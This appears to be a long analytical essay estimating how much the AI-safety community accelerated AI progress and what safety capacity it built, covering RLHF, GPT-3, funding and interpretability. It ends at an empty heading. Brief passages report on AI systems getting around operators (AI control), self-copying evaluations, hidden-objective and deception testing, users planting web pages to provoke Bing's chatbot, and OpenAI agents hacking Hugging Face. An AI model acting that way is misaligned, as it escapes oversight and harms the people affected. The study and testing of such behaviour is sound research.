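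The growth trend in training compute is weak evidence about the advocates' effect because the data include models from DeepMind and OpenAI. The method is also too imprecise to detect the effects people argue about. Training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, so a one-year speed-up would mean models trained with about four times as much compute. Models from 2019 alone differ in training compute by more than a millionfold, so a fourfold shift would not be visible amid that variation.

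Near-simultaneous discoveries are firmer evidence of how much one group sped up a particular idea. If two groups reach the same result four months apart without copying each other, removing the first group would delay the result by about four months. ELMo, GPT-1 and BERT nearly meet this condition, although the BERT paper cites the other two. The method works less well once a result is public, because rivals start copying it and we can't tell when they would have found it themselves.

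Even when several groups build the same thing at the same time, advocacy may have mattered if the groups drew on the same community. In 2022 OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic each built a chat assistant, and Ngo points out that researchers motivated by alignment were deeply involved in all three. Someone at OpenAI who reasoned that another company would release a chatbot anyway was mostly thinking of other people from the same small community. The best counterexample is Google's LaMDA, which its researchers described in February 2022, since it came out of Google's own work on chatbots, not alignment research.

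Comparing laboratories is a more direct test. The table lists three training runs by DeepMind or OpenAI that set compute records and shows how long it took any other organisation to match each one, using Epoch AI's published estimates and dates.

| Operations | Record set by | First matched elsewhere by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 × 10²¹ | DeepMind's AlphaGo, January 2016 | Google's translation system, September 2016 | 8 months |
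| 1.1 × 10²³ | DeepMind's AlphaStar, October 2019 | Google Brain's Meena, January 2020 | 3 months |
| 3.1 × 10²³ | OpenAI's GPT-3, May 2020 | AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1, August 2021 | 14 months |

Between September 2016 and October 2019, neither DeepMind nor OpenAI held the record. It passed from Google to Facebook to Nvidia and back to Google. GPT-3 stands out because no one matched it for more than a year. The company that eventually did, an Israeli start-up, was openly competing with it. For nineteen months, Google published only models that used less computation than Meena. Then, in September 2021, the company described one that used more than six times as much as GPT-3.

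These gaps could understate the advocates' effect, because AI21 Labs and Google had already seen from GPT-3 that scale worked. They could also overstate it. Radford, Sutskever and their colleagues would still have done research without OpenAI, some of them probably at Google, where Sutskever worked when OpenAI recruited him. Google may also have had larger models that it did not publish. Compute also explains only part of the progress, since Epoch AI credits scale with about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the decade to 2024.

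Comparisons from later years are less useful. In July 2024 Meta, where LeCun was chief AI scientist, released a model within one point of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, according to *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*. The Chinese company DeepSeek caused a similar surprise in January 2025. By then, laboratories with no tie to the advocates could clearly follow closely, but that is little evidence of whether they would have led.

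### The published estimates

The remaining method is to ask people who were there. They know who was enthusiastic about what, and when, which no dataset records. But most of them have a stake in the answer, because the more their work sped up AI, the worse it looks.

Ryan Greenblatt published no calculation behind his range of six months to three years, which covers only people with effective altruist motives.

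A commenter on Ngo's history estimates that the safety community sped up AI by at most 24 to 48 months, in contrast to guesses of five years or even decades. The commenter argues that unrelated organisations had been scaling up neural networks since 2012, and that more computing power can substitute for research insight. If so, losing some unusually insightful people would delay progress less than their admirers suppose. A second commenter argues similarly, without giving a number, that Google Brain, Facebook's laboratory, Nvidia and academic researchers would have carried on, though more slowly and with less focus.

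*The counterfactual quiet AGI timeline*, a fictional essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines a world where Yudkowsky never talked to Nick Bostrom, Hassabis or Altman, and where no one took AGI seriously outside science fiction. The public there discovers language models in a "productivity spring" in 2025, about two and a half years after ChatGPT appeared in the real world. The imagined models are already good enough to take over back-office work when people first notice them, so this gap isn't quite an estimate of a speed-up. The essay also warns against reasoning from fictional evidence.

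Hao gives no figure, and Ngo declines on principle to give one. He thinks there are so many possible histories that people can always find one in which their own work made no difference, and that the incentives at AI companies push them to do so. He is confident that alignment researchers did much to advance AI, but not that anyone can reliably say what would have happened without them. His suspicion seems fair of people defending their own careers, but it's a less persuasive reason to give up on estimating, since deciding whether the early field did harm requires at least a rough figure.

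### How far the date could have moved, period by period

From 2012 to 2016, AI risk advocates could hardly have sped up deep learning by more than a few months. Their main contribution was early money for DeepMind. Its first famous result, a program that learned to play Atari games, took less than a hundredth of AlexNet's training compute. Large companies were already recruiting researchers aggressively because of ImageNet. DeepMind's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 drew students and investors to the field, and that publicity may have mattered more than the technical advance, though nobody has measured its effect.

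OpenAI began to matter between 2017 and 2019, but other labs soon had similar results. Nvidia trained a scaled-up version of GPT-2's design seven months after OpenAI announced the original, and Google's T5 came a month after that. It seems reasonable to guess that without OpenAI, language models would have reached that stage three to six months later, possibly more if GPT-2 was what persuaded Nvidia and Google to scale up.

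A large speed-up is most plausible between 2020 and 2022. The other companies took fourteen months to match GPT-3 even with its example to follow, and if progress had depended on cheaper chips alone, matching it would have taken about twenty-seven. These figures suggest that without OpenAI, models of this size would have arrived one to two and a half years later. The top of that range assumes that Google would not have increased its spending at all, which is hard to believe because it had just built Meena. However, Google kept Meena from the public and might have continued to keep its chatbots private for some time.

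ChatGPT's release in November 2022 also brought forward the surge in spending that followed. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of newly sold AI chips grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. However, the advocates are responsible for this period only as far as they are responsible for OpenAI. Someone who thinks a similar laboratory had an even chance of appearing within a year or so would cut the estimate by nearly half.

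Since 2023 the industry has had its own momentum. Ngo cites a figure that AI investment accounted for 39% of American economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, and no small community of researchers could supply or withhold money on that scale. If any one company had withdrawn, its rivals would probably have made up the loss within months. The advocates' earlier work still has some effect, because it contributed to Elon Musk's interest in AI, and he controls SpaceXAI, which owns the largest known AI data centre.

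Adding up the delays would exaggerate the total, because they overlap. A team that discovered pretraining four months late in 2018 could have caught up by 2020. A two-year delay to large language models also wouldn't necessarily delay AGI by two years. Companies starting later would have had better chips and could have moved faster. Language models may also turn out not to be on the main route to AGI, though that looks less likely every year.

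With these discounts, a total of six months to two years seems more plausible to me than a few weeks or a decade. A few weeks seems too short because nobody matched GPT-3 for fourteen months. For a decade, Google would have had to invent the transformer, build Meena and LaMDA, and still leave large language models alone until about 2030 as computing got cheaper every year. Microsoft, Facebook, Nvidia and every Chinese company would have had to leave them alone too.

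## How much did safety researchers' own technical work speed up AI?

Safety researchers did some of the work that put OpenAI and DeepMind ahead of their rivals, and justified it as safety work. The most disputed case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its outputs. Researchers worried about AI risk developed it as a step towards controlling more powerful systems, and OpenAI later used it to build ChatGPT. Paul Christiano, who led the early work, guesses that he made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner. One of his critics estimated that ChatGPT sped it up by two to four months.

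### How RLHF works

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a score called a reward, and adjusts itself to earn more of it. This suits games, which come with scores, but it is unclear how to write a good score for a task like cleaning a table. A program that maximises a bad score may do things its designers never wanted. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) connected this problem to the fears in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and proposed learning the score from people's judgements. The team of six came from OpenAI and DeepMind and included Dario Amodei and Shane Legg.

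Suppose the program controls a simulated robot. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It gives each moment of a clip a number, and the numbers add up to a total. If clips A and B have totals R_A and R_B, the predicted probability that the person prefers A is

P(A over B) = e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B))

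If two clips have equal total scores, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that the person prefers each one. If one clip leads by a point, the model predicts a 73% chance that the person prefers it. Chess ratings predict the winner of a game in much the same way. Training adjusts the reward model so that its predictions best fit the person's choices. Meanwhile, the program practises by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the reward model supplying the score. The person keeps comparing new clips, which improves the reward model. Without fresh comparisons, the program could exploit the reward model's mistakes by finding behaviour that scores well but looks wrong.

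The method was useful only if it took little human time. Contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison and gave feedback on less than 1% of the program's interactions with its environment. With about an hour of human time, Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which they saw no obvious way to write a scoring function by hand.

### From simulated robots to InstructGPT

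Christiano (2023) recounts the later history in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a January 2023 defense of the work against critics within the safety community. He saw RLHF as a first step toward harder methods, in which AI systems help people judge work that they could not judge alone. These methods also depended on learning from expensive human feedback. In mid-2017 Alec Radford helped him try RLHF on a language model, but the results did not justify a larger attempt. Geoffrey Irving then joined OpenAI and built a bigger team, which finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano's team refined the method until it seemed ready for use in products. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021.

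OpenAI's alignment team then applied RLHF to GPT-3, which had learned only to continue text from the internet and often did not do what users asked. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the team hired forty contractors. The contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 further on about 13,000 of these examples, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Next the contractors ranked the model's answers to about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally the researchers used another 31,000 prompts to train the model to give answers that the reward model scored highly. OpenAI called the result InstructGPT.

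Raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to answers from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, raters chose InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% of the time if GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. On tasks that called for answers based only on a supplied text, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

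The small model did not know more or reason better than the large one. GPT-3 could often do the same tasks if the user worded the request carefully, and nearly half of the customers' prompts asked for a piece of writing rather than a correct answer. RLHF mostly made existing abilities easier to use. Christiano argues for this reason that it does little to increase the abilities that make AI dangerous. It could still bring dangerous AI closer, since a more useful product attracts customers and investors, who pay for larger models.

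### Did ChatGPT need RLHF?

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, brought in more money than any earlier AI product. Two months later, Christiano nevertheless wrote that RLHF was not very important to AI companies' income. He thought that supervised fine-tuning worked nearly as well and that other companies would have adopted RLHF once it mattered commercially.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, found this baffling. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he said that RLHF was about the only thing that separated ChatGPT from GPT-3. Christiano answered that it mattered more that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to hold a conversation, made it easy for anyone to try, and released it to a public that had not noticed how good the models already were. He thought a chatbot made by supervised fine-tuning on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

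OpenAI's experiment gives some support to Habryka. Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with a baseline trained with supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning, and raters preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time. If the reinforcement learning had added nothing, the figure would have been 50%.

Richard Ngo also cites the InstructGPT results against Christiano in *What just happened?*, but he misdescribes the best known one. He writes that the 175-billion-parameter model that lost to the small one had already had supervised fine-tuning, when it was plain GPT-3. The result therefore measures the combined effect of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and cannot show how much the reinforcement learning added. Beth Barnes, another safety researcher, told Ngo that InstructGPT had probably learned the tastes of the particular people who rated it. In a preliminary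 check by Ouyang and colleagues, raters who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had. Ngo later conceded that the effect Barnes described could still make the small model's advantage much less impressive.

Developers could also compare two versions of OpenAI's next model, GPT-3.5, the earlier trained without reinforcement learning and the later with it. Christiano thought the difference was real but modest. One person who used the models most days agreed, and saw a much bigger jump from the original GPT-3 to the earlier version of GPT-3.5. Another found the earlier version poor at conversation and ChatGPT much better from the first day. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF either. Both versions had learned from human ratings, since OpenAI trained the earlier one to imitate the outputs that reviewers rated highest. OpenAI may also have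 used different training data for each version.

Microsoft seemed to provide another test of how much RLHF mattered in February 2023, when it added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot, which called itself Sydney, became hostile to some users. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka concluded that the next best technique had produced an "economically unviable" product, and that RLHF had therefore mattered a great deal.

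Christiano blamed bad training for Sydney's failures. Sydney often repeated itself, which he had not seen the earlier version of GPT-3.5 or Google's LaMDA do in early 2022, although neither had used RLHF. Better training examples might have fixed the repetition. Sydney could also search the web, and users were planting pages to provoke it, a problem ChatGPT did not face. Habryka doubted that poor data was the whole explanation. He offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to repair Sydney with supervised training alone, its failures would remain much worse than ChatGPT's.

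One participant suggested that RLHF improves good answers only a little but does much more to prevent bad ones. This fits the evidence best. If so, RLHF would modestly improve results on tests of average quality, but a large company deciding whether to release a chatbot under its own name would care most about the worst answers. RLHF would matter less to how impressive ChatGPT was than to whether a cautious company would release something like it.

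### From billions of dollars to weeks

Habryka estimated that ChatGPT's effect was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, because it had raised OpenAI's value and set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF. Christiano thought $10 billion was far too high until he learned how broadly Habryka was counting AI investment, which Habryka put at $200–500 billion for 2023, including what Google and Microsoft spent internally.

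Habryka also reached the $10 billion figure another way. He guessed that total investment could easily vary by 50% from year to year and that products taking off explained half of that variation, which left $50–125 billion attributable to ChatGPT and other products. A $10 billion effect would make ChatGPT responsible for 8% to 20% of that, which he thought reasonable for the most successful AI product so far. Christiano first objected that assigning credit this way would add up to far more than the actual variation in investment, but then corrected himself. If a hundred independent causes each move investment up or down by $10 billion, the typical total variation is only $100 billion, because the squares of the effects add up, not the effects themselves.

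By Habryka's totals, $10 billion is a 2–5% increase. Christiano guessed that such an increase would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only one year. He separately estimated that AGI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT.

Habryka guessed that each of these dollars would do three to five times as much harm as an average dollar of AI investment, because companies would aim more of the money directly at AGI. He also allowed for one investment drawing in others, and for a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race. In total, he estimated a speedup of eight to sixteen weeks.

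Christiano did not show how he converted a percentage into weeks, but a simple model comes close to his figures. It assumes that progress depends only on computing power and that the supply grows 2.5-fold a year, which is Epoch AI's estimate for newly sold AI chips since 2024. If investment rises by a fraction x and stays that much higher, the industry reaches any given level of computing power ln(1 + x) / ln(2.5) years earlier.

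| Extra investment | Total in 2023 | Rise | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $500 billion | 2% | 1.1 weeks |
| $10 billion | $200 billion | 5% | 2.8 weeks |
| $10 billion, multiplier of 3 | $500 billion | 6% | 3.3 weeks |
| $10 billion, multiplier of 5 | $200 billion | 25% | 12.7 weeks |

Christiano's estimate of one to two weeks fits the first two rows. Habryka's multiplier alone gives between three and thirteen weeks, so his estimate of eight to sixteen weeks also depends on the small chance of a huge effect and on the further investment that ChatGPT attracted. They largely agreed on the size of the initial sum and disagreed mainly about its effect.

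The answer also depends heavily on the total for 2023, which neither of them had looked up. Another participant thought Habryka's figures were too high and guessed that the largest companies would spend a combined $50 billion or so. If that guess was right, and Habryka was right that another $100 billion would go into start-ups, the same $10 billion would be a rise of nearly 7%, equivalent to almost four weeks before any multiplier.

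Later growth in investment makes a single extra $10 billion look smaller. If the money had come only in 2023, and annual spending had reached five times Habryka's totals by the time AGI arrived, the speed-up would be between one and a half and four days. Spending has grown enormously. Ngo quotes a finding that five technology companies now spend more on equipment and buildings than the whole world invests in producing oil and gas.

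But that growth also makes $10 billion look too low as an estimate of the extra money ChatGPT brought into AI. Habryka had already raised his estimate by half, to $15 billion, in early 2023, when he learned that ChatGPT was the fastest-growing consumer product in history. If ChatGPT caused even part of the later surge, the total was far more than that. Much of the money would have come later anyway, and Christiano had suggested that the better question was how many dollars ChatGPT moved forward and by how long.

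Christiano expected the public to discover how good the models were by the release of GPT-4 at the latest, about fifteen weeks after ChatGPT came out. If the whole surge had waited for GPT-4, and AGI had slipped by the same amount, then releasing ChatGPT brought AGI forward by about fifteen weeks. The figure is probably lower, because chip design, research and the training of GPT-4 did not depend on the surge. It could be higher if OpenAI would otherwise have offered GPT-4 only to developers, with no free chatbot. Habryka's range extends to fifteen weeks, while Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks is about a quarter of that or less. Roughly one to two months seems a fair guess.

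The people who developed RLHF are responsible for only part of that speedup. If RLHF accounted for half of ChatGPT's effect, its share would be two to four weeks, or less if another company would soon have produced a similar chatbot. In a footnote he added later, Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020. Three-tenths of a percent of four years is a little over four days, which agrees with his estimate of a few days. He ranked himself among the hundred people who had done the most to accelerate AI, but not the top ten.

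### Ngo's case against the scaling work

Christiano told Habryka that the main argument for a harmful effect was that safety-minded people had helped train language models in the first place, and he thought RLHF was the wrong thing to focus on. Ngo takes up that argument in *What just happened?*. His evidence includes material from Karen Hao's and Sebastian Mallaby's books and his own recollections of working at DeepMind and OpenAI.

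His most serious example is the growth from GPT-1 to GPT-3. Amodei pushed to make GPT-1's successors much larger, partly because he thought alignment research needed better models. He told Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model "strong enough that we can really have a meaningful conversation about human values". Irving agreed, telling Mallaby that his team had struggled to get models to obey instructions and decided to "just make the language models stronger". Amodei then led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 Nvidia processors. According to Ngo, another of Amodei's reasons was to extend OpenAI's lead over China.

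Mallaby counts Christiano among the supporters of aggressive scaling, but Christiano told Ngo that he did not support scaling up GPT-2. Ngo believes that Christiano opposed the strategy inside OpenAI. Safety researchers therefore disagreed about scaling, and the side that favored it, which included Amodei, won.

GPT-3 could have sped up AI far more than RLHF did, since no other company matched it for fourteen months. The effect of safety work here depends on whether OpenAI would have trained it without the safety argument. Sutskever was already asking for thousands more processors in 2017, which suggests that OpenAI would have, though perhaps later or on a smaller scale. Any months gained because of the safety argument are already part of the speed-up from OpenAI's existence, so adding them again would count them twice.

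In 2020 Amodei's team also published a paper on scaling laws, which describe how language models improve with size, training data and computing power. These laws let a company estimate a larger model's performance before paying to train it. Ngo believes the paper did much to persuade academic researchers that AGI was plausible.

Ngo originally cited the paper as an example of Amodei's unwillingness to hold back even a result that would plainly speed up AI. Commenters replied that OpenAI had delayed publishing it for about six months, and one reported hearing from a well-placed source that Amodei had opposed publishing it at all. Ngo admitted that he had inferred Amodei's attitude from his position as senior author and team leader. He withdrew that claim but kept his view of the paper's effect. Six months of secrecy would have delayed that effect, but OpenAI still published the paper well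 before any competitor had a model like GPT-3.

Among projects with a safety rationale, WebGPT has the clearest link to ChatGPT. It was a version of GPT-3 that could look things up on the web, and John Schulman, who had been at OpenAI from the beginning, was working on it in 2021. Ngo, who joined the company that year, remembers Schulman arguing that a model with access to information would be more honest. This argument attracted several researchers whose main interest was alignment. A member of the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", because OpenAI kept the question-and-answer format and the RLHF but dropped the unreliable browsing. Leo Gao, who worked on reinforcement learning at OpenAI, says he told everyone involved at the time that the honesty argument was poor.

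Christiano and Habryka had also disagreed about Schulman. Christiano thought Schulman would have moved to language models after GPT-3 and built something as good as ChatGPT even if nobody had developed RLHF before. Habryka answered that Schulman cared about safety too, and would probably have avoided RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would help commercialise AI. If Habryka is right, Schulman's case is poor evidence that people outside the safety community would have done the same work.

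At DeepMind, Irving began work with Jack Rae in 2020 on Gopher, the company's first large language model. He then led Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind trained with RLHF and presented as alignment research. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had expected the method to be too simple to work, but he said afterwards that "you needed RLHF to build a real chatbot". That is hard to reconcile with Christiano's view that RLHF made little difference. Habryka had told Christiano that, Anthropic aside, OpenAI was the only capabilities-focused company that had set up RLHF for itself. He seems to have overlooked Sparrow, but it does little to weaken his argument, because DeepMind got RLHF from Irving, who had developed it at OpenAI.

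Anthropic's first paper described its early chatbot as a way of tackling alignment directly. Ngo calls this absurd, since the company was building the predecessor of its product Claude. However, Anthropic held back its chatbot, and Amodei has said that this was to avoid speeding up the race. This delay should be counted too, although it lasted only until ChatGPT had appeared.

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising AI that is hard for people to check, accepts many of Ngo's examples. He thinks alignment research will inevitably help sell AI, because many of the faults customers notice are alignment faults. But he also thinks companies compete mainly on how intelligent their models are and only secondarily on alignment. If so, the work Ngo cites that made models larger probably sped up AI much more than the work that made them more obedient.

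### Would others have done it soon anyway?

Christiano argued that safety researchers' work should generally have a small effect on the speed of AI progress, because they are a small fraction of the people working on AI, they are not trying to speed it up, and adding more people to a field at the same time brings diminishing returns. He allowed that the details of a particular case could overturn this.

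The argument that safety researchers were too few to speed up AI much is arguably weak for GPT-3. Headcount is a good guide when people contribute about equally, but a handful of people decide what a company trains next, and Amodei was one of them. The argument is stronger for RLHF, since other researchers had already used human ratings to improve translation and dialogue systems. Christiano and colleagues described their method as a larger version of an existing approach. The alternatives to RLHF were not as good, however. When Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of tasks with instructions, raters liked the results slightly less than those of the baseline with supervised fine-tuning alone.

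In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (February 2023), Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, replied that Christiano had placed too much trust in the efficiency of markets. Investors and companies pick up obvious opportunities quickly only when many informed people compete for them. The few researchers at the forefront of AI felt little commercial pressure before ChatGPT, so an idea that seemed obvious to one of them might have waited a long time for the next. Conjecture also argued that because capabilities research helps people publish, raise money and beat benchmarks, clever people will keep finding reasons why it is good for safety. It therefore wanted overwhelming evidence before accepting such reasons, as most people would before accepting that a theft was justified.

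Conjecture also argues that because AI progress is roughly exponential, a small early gain has large consequences later. This is true only in a limited sense. If a discovery moves the whole curve a week earlier, the difference in capability on any given day grows over time, but AI still reaches any dangerous level only a week sooner. A small early gain becomes a large speed-up only if it also makes later progress faster, for example by attracting investment. A fixed sum of money can also matter more if it comes early, because $1 billion was a much larger share of AI spending in 2018 than it is now.

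Conjecture's strongest objection is that Christiano's reasoning is dangerous if everyone adopts it. If twenty safety researchers each sped up AI by four days, and the effects simply added up, the total would be eighty days, although each researcher could truthfully say they had made little difference. Christiano did not claim that a small effect was no effect. When a commenter suggested that RLHF research must have been neutral if others would have done it anyway, he replied that doing things sooner is the main effect of most work in science and engineering.

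Chain-of-thought prompting gives some idea of how long "soon" can be. The technique improves a model's answers by asking it to write out its reasoning first. According to Conjecture, it took a few years to spread beyond a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text game that used OpenAI's models. Once it was widely known, companies began training models to reason this way, and the models' abilities improved significantly. Ngo reports that Janus, a pseudonymous researcher, knew of the technique more than a year before it became mainstream and did not publicise it because they feared speeding up AI. Gao also pushed EleutherAI, a research group that began with volunteers, to keep quiet about it, although he now doubts that this made much difference.

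Anyone with access to a good language model could have tested this idea in an afternoon, yet it took more than a year to spread. RLHF needed contractors, a reward model and far more engineering, so other companies could plausibly have taken longer to arrive at it. Since ChatGPT, thousands of well-funded people have been looking for such ideas, so a researcher who kept one quiet today would probably delay its discovery by much less.

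## What safety capacity did the field gain, and would it have come anyway?

Someone who was in the field in 2015 recalls that at most thirty people were then doing research on catastrophic risk from AI. Ten years later about 1,100 people worked on AI safety, about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and similar subjects, according to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the newest full headcount. This growth is the main gain to weigh against the months by which the early advocates sped up AI. The advocates deserve credit only for the part that would not have come without them, or would have come much later.

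### People and money

The headcount is based on guesses of how many full-time safety workers each listed organisation had, drawn from staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. It leaves out people who work on safety only some of the time. One reader noticed that every revision had raised the figures for past years, and inferred that the true total might be one and a half to two times as large.

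Some of the list's other entries are generous. It counts 20 people at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University. A commenter on *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, the 2022 version of the count, had said that well under ten of CSET's researchers focused on safety. The list counts another 50 people at the European AI Office, which enforces the European Union's AI law. The early advocates did not create that office.

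The analysis puts growth in technical staff at 21% a year, which is probably too low because it assumes that each organisation has always been its 2025 size. For example, it counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010. Going from 30 technical staff in 2015 to 600 in 2025 requires growth of about 35% a year. One reader had compared the 21% with growth of 30–40% in capabilities research and worried that safety was falling behind. With the lower starting point, the two fields have grown at similar rates, though capabilities research remains far larger.

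Spending has grown faster than staff. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* collects estimates for 2017 and 2019 and adds up the main funders' grants for 2024. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a platform that handles public grant proposals, lists what the large funders gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. The last two rows of the table add up the bulletin's entries.

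| Year | Amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $9 million | Estimated total spending on AI safety |
| 2019 | $40 million | Spending by effective altruists |
| 2024 | $111 million | Grants from the main funds |
| 2025 | $566 million | Grants from eight funders |
| 2026 | $1.85 billion | Expected grants from thirteen funders |

Much of the fivefold jump between 2024 and 2025 comes from a change in what people counted. The 2024 total includes $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts the foundation's commitments for that year at $168 million, because that figure includes security and field-building. The foundation committed $351 million in 2025 and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. Some of that will take years to spend, and the table counts some money twice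 because one funder passed it to another.

The 2017 figure for Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety depends on how to classify its $30 million grant to OpenAI. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), a catalogue of 323 dated events in the field's history, puts the total at $43.2 million, most of which was that grant.

The advocates have a strong claim to credit for the funding. Coefficient and Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund supplied nearly four-fifths of the 2025 total. Tallinn took up the cause after reading Yudkowsky's essays. Coefficient grew partly out of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Holden Karnofsky co-founded both. Without the argument about AI, Coefficient's main funders, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, might well have given more to global health. Few other donors were interested before 2023. Newer donors include the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns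 a large stake in OpenAI. Manifund expects the foundation to give $250 million in 2026. That money exists because OpenAI succeeded, so crediting the advocates with it also means holding them partly responsible for OpenAI.

Increasing funding does not increase the number of researchers at the same rate. Coefficient now says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own staff shortage is the main limit on its giving.

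### Where the outside institutions came from

Three of the best known safety organisations outside the AI companies clearly came out of the field. METR, which tests what AI systems can do on their own, began in 2022 as ARC Evals, a project Beth Barnes led at the Alignment Research Center. Paul Christiano had founded the centre after leaving OpenAI. The project became independent as METR in 2023 and had about 31 staff in 2025. Tallinn's fund gave it $325,000 in 2023.

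Redwood Research, founded in 2021, developed AI control, the study of how to use an AI system safely even if it is trying to get around its operators. Its co-founder Buck Shlegeris was a software engineer at PayPal when he attended an effective altruism conference in 2015. Open Philanthropy gave Redwood $25.4 million between 2021 and 2023, according to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX added $6.6 million through its Future Fund four months before FTX collapsed. Coefficient has now committed more than $70 million over two years.

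Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, opened in 2023, received $882,000 from Tallinn's fund that year, and had grown to about 19 staff by 2025.

It is hard to see who else would have paid for these organisations when they began. Investors have since put about $268 million into safety start-ups, according to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, and people founded 24 new safety organisations in 2024 alone. By then companies could sell AI security and testing, whereas Redwood's research on control had no obvious customer in 2021. A commercial firm also has less reason to publish bad news about the companies that hire it. In 2026, after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped investigate independently.

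### Evaluations and safety frameworks

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could do something catastrophic, whether or not ordinary users would ask for it. ARC Evals ran such tests on GPT-4 and Claude before their release. The testers came from the early field. They wanted to know whether a model could gain resources and copy itself to other computers, a question that also came from the early field and is close to what its writers on instrumental convergence had feared.

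Companies had their own reasons to test for answers that would embarrass them or drive away customers. Governments would also have wanted to know whether a chatbot could help someone make a weapon. Without the field, tests for self-copying would probably have come last, since no customer or regulator was asking for them in 2022.

Of the field's safety gains, published safety frameworks have the best documented origin. These documents state which capabilities would make a company's model too dangerous to train or release without stronger protections. Anthropic published the first in September 2023 and credited ARC Evals with originating the approach. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish their own. It is unclear how much the frameworks restrain the companies, but without the early safety field the idea would probably have taken several more years to appear,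 because companies rarely volunteer conditions under which they would stop selling a product.

### Would interpretability have grown without the movement?

Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to work out what the individual parts of a neural network compute. Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, coined the term. In March 2020 he and his colleagues at OpenAI began publishing *Circuits*, the series of articles that established the subject. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts about 34 papers in the area in 2020 and 657 in 2025.

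Olah attended the same 2015 conference as Shlegeris, where AI risk was the main subject. His attendance shows that he knew the advocates, but not that he got his research programme from them. By then he was working at Google and had already helped produce images of what neural networks detect.

In 2026 a former sceptic wrote that the people who had worried about AI in 2015 had been right to take the technology seriously. This started an argument among effective altruists about whether their movement had made any difference to the field's growth. One participant thought AI companies would have paid for interpretability anyway, because customers do not want a black box. Another offered a rough test, comparing citations of each company's recent interpretability papers with an outside rating of its attention to safety. Anthropic and Google DeepMind led, OpenAI followed, and the other companies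 were far behind.

The comparison between companies is better evidence than the claim about customers. Every AI company has customers who would prefer to understand the product, so if demand were the main cause, the companies should have invested more evenly. But the participant who made the comparison admitted that it came from a crude search. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of research on most subjects, so its high ranking may have little to do with safety.

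The grant records are also inconclusive. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* finds only about $1 million in itemised grants for interpretability, which must understate what donors gave, since *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* lists a single grant of $2.6 million, from Open Philanthropy to EleutherAI in November 2023. Even so, the movement probably contributed more through researchers who joined companies than through grants.

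Universities had their own research on explaining what models do. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* had to drop the bare word "interpretability" from its search because it matched so much ordinary machine learning. By contrast, Richard Ngo says in the comments on *What just happened?* that it is now hard to remember how firmly machine learning researchers once held that networks were black boxes. Both can be true, because without safety field-building, researchers would have gone on explaining individual predictions, while the more ambitious attempt to reverse-engineer whole networks might have started a few years later and with fewer people.

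The same participants disagreed about whether interpretability is worth having. One cited an experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could inspect the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model as an ordinary user would, failed. But one of the successful teams was not allowed to use the main interpretability tool and found the answer by searching the training data. The sceptic among the participants thought the set-up too artificial to prove much. Sam Marks of Anthropic told Ngo that many interpretability researchers consider their own field unhealthy and much of its progress illusory. The count of 657 papers is therefore a poor measure of how much safety has improved.

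### What companies and universities would have supplied

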